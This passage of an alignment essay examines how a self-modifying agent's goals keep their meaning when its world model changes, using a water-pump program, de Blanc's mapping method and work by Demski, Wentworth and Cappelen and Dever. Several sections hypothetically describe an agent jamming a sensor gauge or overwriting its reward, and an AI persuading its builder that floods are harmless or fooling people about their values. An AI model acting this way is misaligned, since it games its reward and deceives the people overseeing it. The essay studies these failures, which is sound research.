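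Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are tables of what the old and new models predict after command x, and A₀ and A₁ are tables of the sensor readings the models predict in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's search started from random mappings and found several local optima, which are mappings that no small change improves. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the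 old third. It split the middle square almost evenly, with 0.503 going to the old second square and 0.496 to the old third. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions a less natural answer, that the agent should stand one step from the right end because the corridor is longer than it thought.

The split doesn't affect that goal, but it can affect others. A tank with four levels has the same structure as the corridor if the program can pump water in or out one level at a time and has float switches only at the top and bottom. Suppose the goal is to end the day at level 3, nearly full, which is worth 1, and every other level is worth 0. The successor's model has five levels, and the water is now at the middle one. Raising it to the fourth level uses electricity worth 0.3.

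| How the mapping treats the new middle level | Value of staying | Value of raising the water | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| As old level 2 | 0 | 0.7 | Raise |
| Split, as in de Blanc's result | 0.496 | 0.7 | Raise |
| As old level 3 | 1 | 0.7 | Stay |

The even split comes from the symmetry of the two models. Reversing the order of the levels and swapping pumping in with pumping out leaves both models unchanged. So any mapping that favors old level 3 has a mirror image that favors old level 2 and fits equally well. But the builder may have chosen "nearly full" because that level held enough water for a day, and whether the new middle level holds that much doesn't depend on the symmetry.

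De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. He assumes that the agent keeps the same commands and sensors, and leaves open what to do when someone replaces them. The method therefore doesn't cover the successor whose driver counts tanks from zero.

### Readings, rewards and water

An agent can avoid ontological crises if its goal refers only to its inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, which maximizes the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the builder cares about the world, and the reward is only a stand-in that the agent may manipulate.

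Suppose the gauge on tank_3 reads "normal" unless the tank overflows, and a program receives a reward of 1 whenever the gauge reads "normal". If the program does nothing, the tank has a 30 percent chance of overflowing tonight. Releasing water early reduces this to 5 percent. The program could also jam the gauge at "normal" or write a 1 into the memory location where its reward arrives.

| What the goal is defined over | Release water early | Jam the gauge | Overwrite the reward |
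|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge reading, scored by the present utility function | 0.95 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Water in the tank, according to the program's model | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Only the third agent releases the water. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski calls the temptation to seize one's own reward the easy problem of wireheading. A known solution is to score predicted futures with the present utility function, as the agent in the second row and Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent both do. This removes the agent's reason to overwrite its reward, but it still has a reason to jam the gauge.

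The agent in the third row needs a model that represents the water separately from the gauge reading, and it can lose that separation when it rewrites itself. As long as nobody jams the gauge, a simpler model without the water would predict the readings just as well. If a successor adopted the simpler model to save memory, its goal would be about the readings instead of the water.

Demski's hard problem concerns agents that try to satisfy people's values while still unsure what those values are. Such an agent may have an incentive to make the values easier to satisfy. If the pump program's goal is to do whatever the builder wants, the program might persuade the builder that floods are harmless.

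### Values about things that may not exist

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, found the same difficulty between people and an AI meant to help them. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, the things in a person's model of the world that they infer rather than observe. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care how these things actually are, not just how they estimate them to be. Someone can want a missing friend to be happy without ever finding out whether the friend is.

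Suppose an AI learns a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. The person ranks any world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

Wentworth thinks an AI should pursue what the variables in a person's model of the world stand for, but some may stand for nothing. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that value. An AI that uses the person's model may make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the things the person values. A successor can face the same choice between its predecessor's model and its own.

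Demski's follow-up uses depression as an example. People talk about it as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that modeled each problem and its links to the others might have no variable for depression. It would serve people badly if it merely convinced them that depression had been cured, or if it went back to their cruder model.

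Wentworth favors finding the best translation between the two models, but Demski thinks this isn't quite right, because there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognize that rather than use the least bad one. He suggests testing instead whether people believe the AI's estimates track what they care about. They can believe this even if they think the AI is a better judge than they are, just as a patient may trust an eminent psychiatrist's view of their depression over their own. The estimates have to track what people care about, because an AI that aimed only to agree with people's own estimates could succeed by fooling them.

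The pump program could judge its successor in the same way. It doesn't need to understand the pressure model to believe that the model's flood warnings are more accurate than its own. But these beliefs don't always produce a consistent ranking of candidates. A commenter on Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) imagined three advisers who report on a hidden coin toss. Z is wrong 1 percent of the time and Y 25 percent of the time, while X outputs 1 exactly when Z is wrong. Someone who hears only X and Y should follow Y, and someone who hears only Y and Z should follow Z. But someone who hears only X and Z should reverse Z's answer whenever X outputs 1. So an agent can prefer Z to Y and Y to X without always preferring Z to X.

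Demski also develops the ghost example, in which a person justifies honesty, hard work and loyalty to family by saying that these values please the ghosts of their ancestors. If the person learns that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values, drop them all, or keep only those they would have held anyway. They might distrust their first reaction and want time to think. An AI that automatically applied the closest mapping would make that decision for them.

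### What a symbol was optimized to reflect

In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Demski adopts teleosemantics, a philosophical theory that bases the meaning of mental states on biological purposes. He puts less weight on biology and holds that a symbol refers to whatever it has been optimized to reflect accurately. He prefers this to the idea that a belief is about whatever it fits best, because a good fit can be accidental and a false belief may not fit its subject at all. For example, a blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London may have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of their surroundings, yet their beliefs are still about those surroundings.

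The two accounts disagree about a miswired gauge. Suppose an electrician has connected tank_3's gauge to tank_2, so the program's "tank_3 level" variable tracks the water level in tank_2. If the best fit determines reference, the variable refers to tank_2 and is accurate. On Demski's account, it refers to tank_3 and is wrong, because its builder designed it to be accurate about tank_3. Demski's answer is more useful to the builder, who needs to know that something requires repair.

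Demski adds that the theory explains why a map is about a city while the city is not about the map, even though each fits the other equally well. The mapmaker adjusts the map to match the city. Similarly, the pump program picks the number to match the water when it writes "3 meters at noon" as a forecast, whereas it moves the water to match the number when the same line is a schedule.

Several processes may be optimizing the same symbol for different purposes. In the 2025 essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski imagines saying "wire" when he means a hose. He is trying to make the word correspond to hoses, while other speakers are working to keep it for wires, so he thinks it correct to say both that he means a hose and that "wire" doesn't mean a hose. Similarly, a successor might retune its "tank_3 level" variable to predict the miswired gauge as well as possible. It would then be optimizing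 the variable for a different tank than the builder did. Calling this a fault requires giving the builder's purpose priority.

The essay's main question is whether optimization has to be part of a thing's history. Philosophers test this with Swampman, a perfectly formed human who comes together by chance in a swamp. Nothing optimized his thoughts, yet they look exactly like optimized thoughts. If history matters, his thoughts at first refer to nothing. If structure is enough, they refer as other people's do, but then so does "1+1=2" when drifting gas happens to form those marks. Demski thinks either answer is reasonable and does not claim a firm conclusion. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the essay, prefers to look at the roles of a system's parts. In a frog, one mechanism produces a state when a fly appears, and another uses that state to aim the tongue. Swampman's brain contains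 such mechanisms, but the drifting gas does not.

Copied software raises a practical version of the Swampman question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that supporters of these theories generally accept that exact physical duplicates can differ in what their mental states refer to. So two drafts with identical code could have goals about different tanks if two teams developed them at different reservoirs. On the historical view, a builder needs records of how a draft came about, as well as its code, to determine what its goals refer to. On the structural view, inspecting the code might be enough.

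Demski equates teleosemantics with an idea in the post *Autonomy as Taking Responsibility for Reference Maintenance*, which treats keeping symbols attached to their objects as a core part of intelligent behavior. An agent can do some of this without settling what reference is. For example, the pump program could release a little water from tank_3 each week and check that "tank_3 level" falls, which would also expose the miswired gauge.

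### Whether reference survives retraining

A neural network has no table that links its internal states to objects. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask why the network's outputs are about anything in particular. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that turns a loan applicant's data into a rating, which the bank reads as a measure of risk. They adapt Kripke's causal account of names, replacing the original act of naming with training. In their account, SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because people labeled the training cases by risk and a scoring rule rewarded the program for matching the labels.

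The details of training can affect what a program's output refers to. Suppose someone mislabels three applicants, A, B and C, as high risk. The output might then be about high risk, or about "being high risk or being one of A, B and C". The choice of scoring rule may also matter. If an applicant is high risk and the program lowers its probability for this from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty rises by less than 2 percent under one common rule, the Brier score, and by half under another, the log-loss score. Cappelen and Dever describe two theories of reference, one for each rule, that would assign different meanings to the same program's output. They suggest choosing the theory that lets the system's users learn the most from it, so on their view the output's meaning can depend partly on what those users need to know.

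Cappelen and Dever then consider programs that change after training. In one example, someone trains a duck detector in Oslo and emails a copy to Austin. In another, someone uses a description of eider ducks to adjust the weights of a Pacific black duck detector until it recognizes eiders. In the case closest to self-modification, a cancer detector keeps adjusting its own categories after training, until its classifications differ from many of its original labels. It might have become better than people at finding cancer, started tracking a medically better category because "cancer" is a confused one, or drifted to tracking some uninteresting feature of blood chemistry. Cappelen and Dever think it quite plausible that many such questions have no predetermined answer, and that people will settle them as they develop habits of interpreting these systems.

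Leaving the question open creates a practical problem for the builder of a self-modifying agent. A builder who requires every new version to match the original labels will reject both the detector that improved and the one that drifted. Later evidence, such as which patients became ill, might help the builder tell the two apart. But the builder still has to decide in advance whether the second detector, with its new category, counts as keeping the old goal or replacing it.

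Cappelen and Dever also draw on Gareth Evans, who argued that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. In his example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. As they learn more about the newcomer, "Turnip" comes to refer to him. On this account, if workers replaced tank_3, the program's "tank_3" would in time refer to the new tank. But the miswired gauge would also eventually make "tank_3" refer to tank_2. The builder wants only the first change, so a theory that explains how reference shifts doesn't show which shifts a goal should follow.

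### A mapping and a score

A defender of the computational view can reply that none of this requires a theory of reference. The builder needs a program that maps the successor's states to the old ones and a score for how well it works. De Blanc's method, for example, uses only tables of predictions and a measure of mismatch. The difference between a goal about water and a goal about readings is also computational, because it depends on which variables in the model a command can change.

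Yudkowsky supports part of this reply in *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012). He imagines an AI whose computer is shipped to another continent. It expects a blue sky, sees a night sky, and corrects its belief. It can correct any particular belief this way without a concept of truth, as long as it represents the belief and the sky separately. He thinks it needs the general concept of truth to reason about which ways of forming beliefs work best, which is part of what a self-modifying agent does. A defender might answer that it can compare methods by how well they predict later observations.

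De Blanc's measure can give a wrong mapping the same score as the right one. Suppose the old model has two states that differ only in whether tank_3 fills from a spring or from a river. One command swaps the pipes, and no sensor can distinguish the two states. The successor's model has two states with the same structure. One mapping matches spring with spring, and another matches spring with river. Both have a mismatch of exactly zero. If the goal is to use spring water, the second mapping can make the successor use river water. The mistake cancels out if the successor also gets its belief about the current pipe through this mapping, but not if it gets that belief from a technician's note.

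The defender can say that the score left out relevant data, and that including the technician's notes would break the tie. That is a good answer, and in practice more data will often identify one mapping. But whoever adds the notes to the score has to know that the notes are about these two pipes.

The miswired gauge is a bigger problem for the reply. Suppose the old program and its successor both read the gauge that the electrician connected to tank_2. Their models can agree completely, giving the mapping a perfect score, while neither program protects tank_3. The score only compares the models with each other, so it can't detect an error they share. The builder could add a third source, such as a measuring stick in the tank, and the check would still only compare procedures, as the computational view requires. But the builder has to put the stick in tank_3, because the goal is about that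 tank. So to judge the mapping, the builder has to know which tank "tank_3" refers to, but doesn't need a theory of what makes it refer to that tank.

That knowledge also affects how the builder should use the score. A search for the best mapping nearly always returns something, so the builder needs a rule for when the successor should stop and ask, as Demski wanted. A limit on the total mismatch would be a poor rule. A completely different model of the weather might raise the total but do no harm if the successor's states for the tanks still match, but a small mismatch about which levels count as an overflow could flood the reservoir. The builder should therefore give most weight to mismatches that change which actions the goal favors, and check those against the tank.
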